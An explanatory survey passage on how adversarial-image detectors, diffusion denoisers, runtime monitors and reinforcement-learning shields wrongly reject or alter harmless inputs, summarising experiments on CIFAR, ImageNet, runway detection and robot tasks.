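Researchers usually measure false positives on clean images from the same dataset they used to build the detector. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), for example, reports a rate of about 1% on standard test images and calls the resulting loss of accuracy negligible. That is fair for those images, but the rate is weak evidence of how often the detector would wrongly flag photos taken through a dirty lens.

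Yun and colleagues tested altered but harmless versions of CIFAR-10 images, using the same threshold as for the clean images.

| Harmless change | False positives, original threshold | False positives, threshold reset for that change |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

The detector handled mild changes in lighting well but rejected nearly four fifths of the pixelated images. The classifier probably misclassified many of those images, so some of the rejections were harmless. A separate test avoids this problem by counting only images for which adding noise did not change the classifier's answer. In that test, strong noise still raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 17.5%.

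Resetting the threshold brought every rate back to about 5%, but this requires harmless images of the new kind and may let more attacks through. In a related analysis of 12 combinations of datasets and networks, a threshold set only on cropped images caught 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged 27% of mirrored images. A threshold set on a mixture of cropped, mirrored and noisy images caught 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged only about 4% of mirrored images.

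All these changes are artificial. There is much less evidence on ordinary photographs that come from a different source, though the same problem could arise there. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, built a detector that tests whether a batch of images differs statistically from a reference set of clean images. They point out that a harmless difference may also trigger it, and suggest that a flagged batch could go to other defences or to a person for inspection, which may harm legitimate users less than outright rejection. But a false-alarm rate for whole batches doesn't measure how often a detector rejects a single unusual photograph among many ordinary ones, which is how a rare user's picture would normally arrive.

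## What do denoisers do to clean images unlike their training data?

A denoiser rewrites every image it receives, attacked or not, and unlike a detector it never rejects one. Many recent denoisers use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns by removing random noise from training pictures. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) turned such a model into a defence called DiffPure, and later diffusion denoisers use the same two-step method.

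### Adding noise and removing it

The software first adds noise to an image $x$, up to a chosen time $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost nothing but noise):

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a fresh set of random pixel values, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes, so the picture fades as the noise grows. The diffusion model then runs the process backwards from $t^*$ to 0, removing a little noise at each step, and the classifier receives the result.

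For the usual attacks on CIFAR-10, DiffPure sets $t^*$ to 0.1. With the standard noise schedule for such models, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The attack can change each pixel by at most 0.06 on that scale, so the noise swamps it. Large shapes survive because the noise tends to average out over the many pixels they cover.

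Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases the content. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes clean and attacked images easier to tell apart as groups, which favours a later $t^*$. They also proved that, with high probability, the purified image lies no further from the clean original than

$$\|a\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)} - 1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*)$$

where $a$ is the attacker's change, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$. For a clean image the first term is zero, but the other two remain. This is only an upper limit, but it shows that more noise gives a clean image more room to move.

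Raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 increased DiffPure's accuracy under one attack on CIFAR-10 from 77.4% to 81.4%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. As Nie and colleagues increased $t^*$ further, clean accuracy kept falling, and accuracy under attack eventually fell too, because the noise was erasing information needed to classify the images.

### The pull towards familiar images

Many different originals could have produced the same noisy picture, and the diffusion model favours those that were common in its training data. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call it a "purification error" when the model returns an image of a different class. They illustrate this with two clusters of data on a line, where denoising can move a noisy example from one cluster into the other.

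Making the clusters unequal shows why rare images are at greater risk. Suppose that one training image in a thousand is of a rare type, the rest are of a common type, and the two types lie a distance $D$ apart. The software adds noise of standard deviation $s$ to a rare image, and the noisy copy happens to land where the image started. The odds that an ideal denoiser returns the rare type are then

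$$\frac{w_{\text{rare}}}{w_{\text{common}}}\,e^{D^2/2s^2}$$

where each $w$ is a type's share of the training data. With $D = 3$ and $s = 1$, the denoiser turns the rare image into the common type about 92% of the time. If the two types were equally common, it would do so only about 1% of the time. Halving the noise would save the rare image almost every time, even at one in a thousand. A classifier that saw the original might have had no trouble with it.

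This calculation gives the direction of the effect but not its size, because real images have thousands of pixels and real denoisers are not ideal. Nguyen and colleagues show the effect in a photograph of a panda with a bamboo stick. At noise levels well above DiffPure's usual setting, an older denoiser first removes details such as the stick and eventually the panda's recognisable shape.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purifying attacked images with a denoiser moved them further from their clean originals rather than closer. On CIFAR-10, the distance rose from about 1.1 before purification to 3.6 after. Structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Purification also increased the distance on ImageNet, and when the starting image contained harmless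 random noise instead of an attack.

Liu and Wei attribute the protection to two other effects, one of which is that the diffusion model moves similar images closer together. When they fixed the model's random numbers, a cloud of slightly different versions of one picture shrank to about a quarter of its original radius, which leaves little of the attacker's change. But the cloud shrinks around the purified version of the clean image, which differs from the original, and Liu and Wei attribute a slight drop in accuracy on clean images to that difference.

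The other effect is that attackers cannot predict the random noise. When Liu and Wei let the attack use the same random numbers as the defence, accuracy under attack fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. The remaining accuracy rose with the amount of noise, from 0.1% after 10 noise steps to 23.7% after 100 and 35.3% after 150, so a diffusion denoiser that barely changes the image gives hardly any protection once the attack has the random numbers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared diffusion denoisers with blurring and JPEG compression and found that these simpler filters change clean images less.

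### Recoloured photographs

Chen and Lu argue that ordinary clean accuracy cannot measure all of this damage. The test photographs usually come from the same collection as the denoiser's training pictures, so few differ much from them. Developers often train classifiers on altered copies of each picture as well, such as recoloured or cropped ones, a practice called data augmentation. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise a cat of an unusual colour, but a denoiser without that training may alter the cat's appearance before the image reaches the classifier.

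Nie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours and that DiffPure could not defend against colour-related corruptions.

To test the effect on classification, Chen and Lu made 20 new versions of ImageNet, each recoloured to match a different sample image. They compared three diffusion denoisers (DiffPure, ScoreOpt and MimicDiffusion) with their own alternative, MAEP. MAEP trains on pairs of attacked and clean images, with part of each picture hidden, and learns to turn the attacked image into the clean one. Unlike the diffusion denoisers, it does not add noise and then remove it.

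Recolouring the photographs lowered accuracy about twice as much with the diffusion denoisers as with MAEP. The objects stayed the same, so the difference must come from how the denoisers handled the new colours. Recolouring may also have made the photographs harder for the classifier, but that would affect every denoiser's score.

Chen and Lu then tested the denoisers on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with common corruptions, focusing on corruptions that affect colour. Performance again fell more with the diffusion denoisers, and ScoreOpt did especially badly. However, the test measured accuracy under attack, so its results don't separate damage to legitimate images from loss of protection.

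### A denoiser from another dataset

In a third experiment, Chen and Lu used denoisers trained on CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-100, and vice versa.

| Denoiser | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0% | 81.7% | 0% |
| DiffPure, trained on the same dataset | 89.6% | 89.5% | 62.0% | 61.2% |
| DiffPure, trained on the other dataset | 94.5% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 40.0% |
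| MAEP, trained on the same dataset | 92.3% | 88.7% | 73.7% | 76.2% |
| MAEP, trained on the other dataset | 91.6% | 84.7% | 75.4% | 68.8% |

With a denoiser trained on the same dataset, DiffPure lowered clean accuracy by about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and almost 20 on CIFAR-100. MAEP lowered it by 2.5 and 8 points. The losses are probably larger on CIFAR-100 because many of its hundred classes look alike, so a small alteration can make an image of one class look like another.

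The swapped DiffPure lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on either dataset but gave about 20 points less protection, much as if it had made weaker changes to every image. The two datasets are similar collections of tiny photographs, so the images may not have differed much from the denoiser's training data. The swapped DiffPure's scores are all round numbers, which may mean that the test sample was small. Even so, this experiment counts against a simple rule that a denoiser does more damage to clean images the less they resemble its training data. The evidence for such damage is stronger for colour.

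On ImageNet, the classifier alone got 80.9% of clean images right. With MAEP it got 78.0%, or 77.8% when MAEP had trained only on CIFAR-10. With DiffPure or ScoreOpt, both trained on ImageNet, it got about 70%. Chen and Lu copied those two results from earlier papers, which may have used a different version of the classifier, so the 11-point loss is less certain than MAEP's 3-point loss. DDA, a diffusion denoiser designed to repair corrupted photographs, kept clean accuracy at 77.9% but gave little protection, with only 1.4% accuracy under attack.

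MAEP may not protect as well as the table suggests, because the attacks were non-adaptive, meaning they targeted the classifier without accounting for the denoiser. Such attacks make any denoiser look better. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.8% against an attack designed to get through it, far below the 89.5% in the table. MAEP lacks the random noise that makes DiffPure harder to attack, so an attack designed for MAEP might reduce its accuracy even more. Chen and Lu's results therefore show that MAEP loses less accuracy on clean images, but not that it protects equally well.

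MAEP's own losses seem to have a different cause. It was more accurate on attacked CIFAR-100 images than on clean ones, which would be odd if it only removed attacks. Chen and Lu suggest that this kind of denoiser learns to subtract a typical attack and does so even when the image is clean. To test this, they subtracted attacks from clean CIFAR-10 images and gave the results to an undefended classifier, whose accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%.

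### Small text and repeated passes

Some damage comes from how developers install a denoiser. Lin and colleagues, whose denoiser erased small text when the software first shrank the photograph, also tested an agent that chose one of five products on a web-shop page. Its accuracy on clean pages fell by 16.5 percentage points when the software shrank the page, and by 3.0 points at full resolution, where the uncertainty range included zero.

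With the denoiser, the agent chose correctly on 85% of pages that contained a visibly altered product photo. With simpler changes such as JPEG compression, at settings that did no more harm on clean pages than the denoiser, it chose correctly on at most 40%. These attackers did not know about the denoiser either.

Because the noise is random, the same clean photograph can produce a right answer on one pass and a wrong one on the next. On photographs with text, Lin and colleagues found that a single pass at full resolution lowered accuracy by 10.8 points on average. Taking the most common answer over 20 passes reduced the drop to 4.0 points. Each pass took about 1.4 seconds, so 20 passes would take about 28 seconds if run one after another, which is too slow for many uses.

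### More noise, closer to the input

NADD, Nguyen and colleagues' method from January 2026, adds far more noise than DiffPure does. Early in the reverse process, it repeatedly steers the image towards a point a short, random distance from the picture the user submitted. The steering has to stop before the process ends, because when the researchers left it on throughout, the denoiser rebuilt the attack along with the picture and accuracy under attack was close to zero.

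On ImageNet, NADD's accuracy was 76.2% on clean images and 44.2% under attack, compared with 71.5% and 38.7% for DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, the two had nearly the same clean accuracy (90.2% for NADD), but NADD reached 59.5% under attack and DiffPure 46.8%. Raising NADD's initial noise hardly changed its clean accuracy, so stronger noise doesn't necessarily do more damage if the method keeps the image near its starting point.

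This approach might especially help unusual images, because the correction depends on the user's own picture rather than on what was common in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues tested it only on the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, so their results don't show whether it would preserve an unusual image, such as one of a strangely coloured cat.

### Damage without an alarm

DiffPure lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost 20 points without flagging any images, so a count of false alarms would have been zero. The classifier may even assign high confidence to a wrong answer, because the altered image can be a good example of the wrong class.

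An operator could run the classifier on both the original and the purified image and compare the answers. In live use, however, a disagreement could mean either that the denoiser removed an attack or that it damaged a harmless image, and the operator cannot tell which without knowing what the image shows. Developers do know this for a labelled test set, so they can detect the damage there, but only for the kinds of image they thought to include.

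## How often do runtime monitors reject correct predictions in unfamiliar conditions?

A runtime monitor accepts or rejects a model's prediction without altering the image, so researchers with a labelled test set can count how many correct predictions it rejects. This count is often high in unfamiliar conditions because many monitors measure how unusual an image looks, which is only loosely related to whether the model's prediction is wrong.

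### How a monitor decides

A monitor first gives each input a score. The simplest score is the model's own confidence, which for an image classifier is the highest probability it gives to any class. If the classifier gives a photo 55% for cat, 40% for dog and 5% for everything else, the score is 0.55.

Other monitors look at features, the numbers that the network computes from an image just before it picks a class. One common score measures how far these features lie from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the usual version, called the Mahalanobis distance:

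$$\text{distance}(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average list for training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary. A difference of a given size counts for more in a feature that normally varies little.

A third kind of monitor records the lowest and highest value of each feature among the training images, and accepts a new image only if all its features fall within those ranges.

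The box method gives a yes or no directly, but with the other scores, developers have to choose a threshold. A monitor that requires a confidence of at least 0.7 would reject the photo above even if it did show a cat. A lower threshold would accept the photo, but also more of the model's mistakes.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's real task is to catch the model's errors, and that detecting OOD inputs is a poor substitute. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ for the true one. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

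$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal OMS monitor accepts all and only the inputs in the model's scope, $\mathcal{D}_f$, whereas an ideal OOD detector accepts those from the same source as the training data. The OOD detector therefore accepts familiar images that the model misreads, which makes the system less safe, and rejects unfamiliar images that the model reads correctly, which makes the system less useful. The scope also depends on the model, so if developers replace the model with a better one, an OMS monitor should reject fewer images, but an ideal OOD detector would still reject the same ones.

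Guérin and colleagues tested a classifier that got 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 images right. When they doubled the brightness, it still got 80.4% right, so a detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct predictions for every error. Accuracy fell to 55.2% at three times the original brightness and 37.9% at four times.

The researchers then tested a perfect OOD detector on a larger scale. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine OOD sets: three of new classes, three of changed conditions (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three of adversarial attacks. With two network architectures, this made 54 combinations. No perfect detector exists, so they simulated one using their knowledge of which set each image came from.

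For new classes, the detector's precision was always 100%, meaning that the model had misclassified every image the detector rejected. This follows from the definition, since a classifier that knows only cats and dogs has no correct answer for a frog. The detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also misclassified some familiar images. With changed conditions and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of errors, and its precision fell well below 100%, meaning that it also rejected images the model had classified correctly.

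The accuracies above give a rough idea of the drop. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of original images and images at three times the brightness. The perfect OOD detector rejects all the bright images, but the model misclassifies only 45% of them, so the other 55% of rejected predictions are correct. The detector catches about 88% of all the model's mistakes, and the rest are on original images.

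Across the 54 combinations, a box monitor caught 75% of errors on average, with a precision of 68%, so roughly a third of the predictions it rejected were correct. Guérin and colleagues raised the share of errors caught to 77%, at about the same precision, by leaving out training images that the classifier had misclassified, since these outliers stretch the boxes.

### What OOD detectors react to

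Real OOD detectors also confuse new objects with familiar objects in new conditions. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 photographs of objects outside the classes that ImageNet classifiers are trained on, choosing photographs that otherwise resembled ordinary ImageNet pictures. They tested whether detectors scored these photographs as more anomalous than altered pictures of objects from the training classes.

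In comparisons between a sketch of a known object and a photograph of an unknown one, a modern detector called ViM scored the sketch as more suspicious about 68% of the time. Scoring by the classifier's confidence alone did so about 54% of the time. Classifiers misread many sketches, so some of these high scores were justified. But confidence was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it scored the wrong answer as more suspicious 77% of the time, compared with 65% for ViM.

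In one of their examples, the classifier recognised a photograph of an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and ViM scored it as more familiar than 99% of the unknown objects. After the researchers zoomed in, the classifier was still right and 98% confident, but ViM scored the photograph as more familiar than only 61.6% of the unknown objects. A ViM threshold strict enough to reject three quarters of the unknown objects would therefore also reject the zoomed-in photograph.

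Li and colleagues suggest that distance-based scores make mistakes because they count every feature, although only a few help to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. Developers cannot easily do the same, because the useful features differ from one kind of unfamiliar image to another, and finding them requires examples of such images. Confidence scores have a different weakness, since a model can be unsure about an ordinary but ambiguous image.

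### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Comparing monitors requires counting both the errors a monitor stops and the correct predictions it discards. Guerin and colleagues define three measures for this. Let $R^S(x)$ score the safety of the outcome after the system processes input $x$, and let $R^M(x)$ score how well the system does its job. The subscript $f$ stands for the model alone, $(f,m)$ for the model with its monitor, and $f^*$ for a model that is always right.

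$$\text{safety gain} = \int p(x)\left(R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_f(x)\right)dx$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \int p(x)\left(R^S_{f^*}(x) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x)\right)dx$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \int p(x)\left(R^M_f(x) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x)\right)dx$$

The safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, and the residual hazard is the danger that remains. Together they equal the danger of running the model alone. In the simplest version, each input scores 0 or 1. The safety gain is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects, and the availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects. Dividing the availability cost by the model's accuracy gives the share of correct predictions that the monitor rejects.

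The weight $p(x)$ is how likely the input is across all the conditions in which the system should work. Availability cost is therefore an average, and like an overall false-positive rate, it can be low even when losses are heavy in a rare condition.

### Finding a runway

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues used these measures on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Under their strict standard, a prediction was wrong if the model missed the runway, marked something else as a runway or outlined the runway too inaccurately. On 2,212 computer-generated test images, the model was wrong 20.2% of the time.

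The study tested three monitors. The first compares the aircraft's position and angle with the range for which engineers designed the system. The second, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, measures four simple properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The third, an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, draws boxes around the network's internal values for correct detections.

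| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Errors rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the model's errors but reduced availability by about 0.3. This is a poor tradeoff, because they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the OMS monitor was much more likely to reject a wrong prediction than a right one. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

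The first monitor accounts for about half of the combined availability cost, but its rejections are arguably not mistakes, because it rejects images from positions in which nobody intended the system to work. Among the images it accepted, the other two monitors still discarded 24% of correct predictions while catching 33% of errors.

The researchers then corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. They tested only the second and third monitors on these images, because the first uses only the aircraft's position and angle.

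| Corruption | Model's accuracy | OOD monitor: errors rejected | OOD monitor: correct predictions rejected | OMS monitor: errors rejected | OMS monitor: correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 76% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 71% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Light noise | 68% | 100% | almost 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Medium noise | 40% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 37% |
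| Medium frosted blur | 61% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

The OOD monitor rejects too many predictions in fog and noise. In light noise, the model was right about two thirds of the time, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct predictions. It rejected only about a fifth of the images with medium frosted blur, even though the model did worse on them. Noise changes the four properties a lot and frosted blur changes them less, regardless of how each affects the model's accuracy.

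The OMS monitor discarded far fewer correct predictions, but in noise it was worse than chance, rejecting right answers more often than wrong ones. This is probably because it examines only what the model detects, so it may have nothing to examine when noise makes the model miss the runway entirely. Guérin and colleagues argue for a better target for monitors, but a monitor built for that target can still fall far short of it.

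The engineers specified this system for clear daylight without fog, so the rejections in fog may not be mistakes either. They didn't specify anything about camera noise, so the losses there are easier to count as damage.

An average over all landings would hide these rejections. If heavy fog affected 1% of landings and the rest resembled the ordinary test images, the OOD monitor's availability cost would rise only from 0.150 to 0.155, even though the monitor discards 94% of correct predictions in heavy fog.

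Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, found similar problems. Their monitors use conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to predict when a car's object detector will miss something. Two standard methods had availability costs of about 0.21 and safety gains of 0.18 and 0.19. A monitor that rejected images at random had an availability cost of 0.24 and a safety gain of 0.20. These small differences mean little, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor on the same images, and here they don't.

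Availability costs were higher when the researchers counted only misses that could lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead, which occurred in roughly one image in 200. A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of these misses, but its availability cost was 0.77. The researchers' own monitor caught none, with an availability cost of 0.03.

### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

A monitor's threshold may not suit conditions that its developers did not foresee. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this with 24 monitors and nine threats, including new classes, changed conditions and attacks. They chose each threshold in four ways: with ordinary images alone, and with ordinary images plus either the threat the monitor would later face, the other eight threats, or all nine.

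Thresholds worked best when developers had examples of the threat the monitor would face. This finding is of limited use, because people install monitors largely to guard against surprises, and developers with such examples could simply train the model on them. Adding examples of the eight other threats did not make up for lacking examples of that one. Dang and colleagues advise developers who don't know what to expect to set thresholds using ordinary images alone.

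The choice also depends on what developers try to maximise. A popular measure is F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of errors that the monitor rejects:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the model is wrong on 70% of the images used to set the threshold, a monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 70% and an F1 of 0.82. In 116 of 864 runs, choosing the threshold that maximised F1 produced a monitor that rejected every test image. An alternative is the g-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct predictions accepted. A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero.

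The following results all come from the same monitor and the same scores, under a simple adversarial attack. Dang and colleagues picked this case because the threshold had such a large effect. For the F1 row, they first balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions.

| Images used to set the threshold | Measure maximised | Errors rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
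| Ordinary | F1 | 97% | 45% |
| Ordinary | g-mean | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary and this attack | g-mean | 88% | 29% |
| Ordinary and eight other threats | g-mean | 61% | 16% |

The area under the ROC curve was 0.848 in every row. Many papers report only this figure, but readers can't tell from it whether the monitor would discard a sixth of the correct predictions or almost half.

Thresholds can also fail when the task changes. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch a simulated robot arm and raise an alarm when the arm seems about to fail. One monitor, with its threshold set to interrupt 5% of successful attempts, interrupted 26.5% of them on unfamiliar tasks.

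### Is it prudent to reject the unfamiliar?

Defenders of OOD monitors can reply that nobody has the right answers while a system is running. Researchers can measure a model's scope on a labelled test set, but its accuracy in an untested condition is unknown. A change in conditions usually lowers accuracy substantially, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason for rejecting such inputs. Dario and colleagues say their OOD monitor follows a precautionary principle. They add that fog and noise of this kind are fairly rare in practice, so a high rejection rate there is acceptable.

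The rarity of unfamiliar conditions is a weak defense of monitors that reject correct predictions, because it means only that the average harm will be low. An airline that often flies to a foggy airport could still lose the system regularly. If the system is needed most in bad conditions, losing it then also does the most harm.

Caution is a better argument, especially where an error could be fatal and a pilot can take over, but it can also justify rejecting every image. Suppose that each error is $c$ times as bad as a needless rejection. On the ordinary runway images, using all three monitors is better than using none if $0.097c > 0.311$, which means $c$ is above about 3.2. But once $c$ is above about 4.6, rejecting every image is better still, because the errors that the monitors miss would outweigh the remaining correct predictions. A crash is surely more than 4.6 times as bad as a needless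 rejection, so if every error risked a crash, caution would favour not using the model at all over using it with these monitors.

The argument also applies only while the model's accuracy is unknown. Engineers can add fog or noise to labelled images and measure the model's accuracy on them, as Dario and colleagues did. They can then decide condition by condition whether to reject predictions, and train the model on the conditions where it does badly. Engineers will always fail to anticipate some conditions, and rejection remains a sensible default for those if the system has a safe fallback.

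A system can sometimes check a prediction without knowing the correct answer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a model that predicts where several points on the runway appear in an image. Software then uses the runway's known shape to calculate how inconsistent those points are with one another. When the researchers simulated predictions that placed some points 184 metres too far away, this measure distinguished them from normal predictions. Such a check would not reject a prediction merely because the image was unusual, though it might miss an error that shifted all the points consistently.

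How many needless rejections a system can tolerate depends on what a rejection does. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' main example, an alarm stops the robot and makes it start again. The researchers assume that a reset is ten times the burden of a typical successful attempt. A failed attempt runs until time is up, a burden equal to about 0.23 resets, so an early alarm can save at most that much. A false alarm adds a burden of up to about 1.3 resets, because the robot has to start again on a task it would have completed. With about six successes for every failure, even a detector that spotted every failure instantly would do more harm than good if it interrupted more than about 3% of successful attempts. For a second robot model, the limit was just over 2%. These limits leave out any damage a failing robot might do, and preventing that damage could justify many more false alarms.

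## How much safe behaviour do shields prevent?

When a runtime monitor rejects a prediction, another component must determine the response, whereas a shield determines the response itself. If a shield wrongly overrides a harmless action, the car brakes or the aircraft climbs unnecessarily. How often this happens depends largely on how well the shield's designers can describe its operating environment.

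### Building a shield

To build a shield, designers need a model of how the system moves, a set of unsafe states, a calculation of which actions keep the system safe, and a rule for replacing the others. A state is everything that matters about the system at one moment, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, describe the calculation for a controller that picks a new action at regular intervals. The software divides the possible states into small cells, and for each cell and action it works out where the system could be one interval later. It discards every cell that contains an unsafe state. It then discards every cell in which all the available actions could lead to a discarded cell, and repeats this step until nothing more drops out. From any cell in the remaining set $S$,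 some action is certain to keep the system within $S$. In cell $\mu$, the shield allows the actions

$$\nu(\mu) = \{a : \text{every cell that } a \text{ could lead to from } \mu \text{ is in } S\}$$

and replaces any other action with one of these. Such a shield is maximally permissive, because allowing any further action could take the system to a cell from which the model guarantees no way of staying safe.

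A shield is permissive only relative to its model. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, list guaranteed correctness and minimal interference as the two properties a shield should have. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines minimal interference strictly, as intervening only if the system would otherwise surely break the safety rule at some point. A shield with an imperfect model has to intervene whenever the model cannot rule out a violation, including many times when none would have happened.

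### Braking on ice and on a dry road

A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes with constant deceleration $b$ stops after a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A simple shield could brake as soon as the nearest obstacle is within the distance the car needs to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that distance is 100 m on ice, if the car can brake at perhaps 2 m/s², but only 25 m on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s². If the designers don't know the road conditions and assume ice, the shield will brake on a dry road for an obstacle 60 m ahead, although the car could safely keep its speed for another 35 m. On a dry road, the shield prevents every safe manoeuvre that involves driving at 20 m/s with an obstacle between 25 and 100 m away. Where the driver can see only 50 m ahead, it limits the car to 14 m/s, half the speed that would be safe on a dry road.

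The opposite mistake is worse. If the shield assumes a dry road and the road is icy, the car starts braking 25 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 17 m/s.

A shield that assumes the worst case prevents the most safe behaviour in good conditions, which for a car are usually the common ones. The effect would therefore show up in average performance, unlike a chatbot filter's errors on rare questions about specialist chemistry.

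Dividing the states into cells makes the shield even more conservative, because it has to treat every point in a cell like the worst one. If each cell covers a range of 5 m/s, a car at 20 m/s shares a cell with cars at almost 25 m/s, so the shield has to allow 39 m for stopping on a dry road instead of 25 m.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated game in which a player hits a ball to keep it bouncing. They used a rigorous method to calculate which cells the ball could reach. When the calculation advanced in steps of 0.002 time units, the resulting shield classed the starting position as unsafe. With steps of 0.001, they proved that the player could keep the ball bouncing from that position, but the calculation took 41 hours instead of 24.

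The researchers' own method tests a few sample points in each cell and took 19 minutes on the same grid. The shield allowed no unsafe outcomes in a million test games with a player acting at random. But sampling can miss a cell that the ball could reach, so the method gives strong statistical evidence of safety but does not prove it.

### Stricter limits

In many settings every action carries some risk, so the shield blocks an action only if its risk over a set number of steps exceeds a threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the safest ones.

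In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested shields with different risk thresholds in a two-player version of Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. The players were agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. In one set-up, agents whose shield blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of collision scored slightly lower during training than agents whose shield tolerated a 50% risk. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, so the opponent sometimes finished first.

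The number of steps a shield looks ahead can matter much more. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues tested a shield with a 5% threshold on a simulated task. The agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints were riskier.

| Steps the shield looked ahead | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
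|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Much of the reward lost here came from dangerous behaviour, so the drop from 30.35 to 8.27 overstates how much safe behaviour the shield prevented. This shield had to estimate the probability of each outcome from the agent's experience. A better comparison is with a second shield that used the true probabilities. With that shield, the agent earned 19.86, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. At about the same level of safety, having to estimate the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half.

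### Too little data

A shield that learns its model is least reliable in unfamiliar states. It estimates a range of possible risks for each action, and the range narrows as the agent gains experience. Suppose the limit is 20% and the estimated risk lies between 10% and 30%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it.

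Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to calculate such ranges, shows how much experience a cautious shield needs. After $n$ tries, the true risk lies, with a confidence of at least $1-\delta$, within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed risk. Suppose that an action has gone wrong in 2% of tries, that the limit is 5% and that the designers want 90% confidence. After 50 tries, the true risk could still be as high as 19%, so a cautious shield blocks the action. It would allow the action only after about 1,700 tries. An equally safe action in a common situation reaches that number quickly, but in a rare situation it may never do so.

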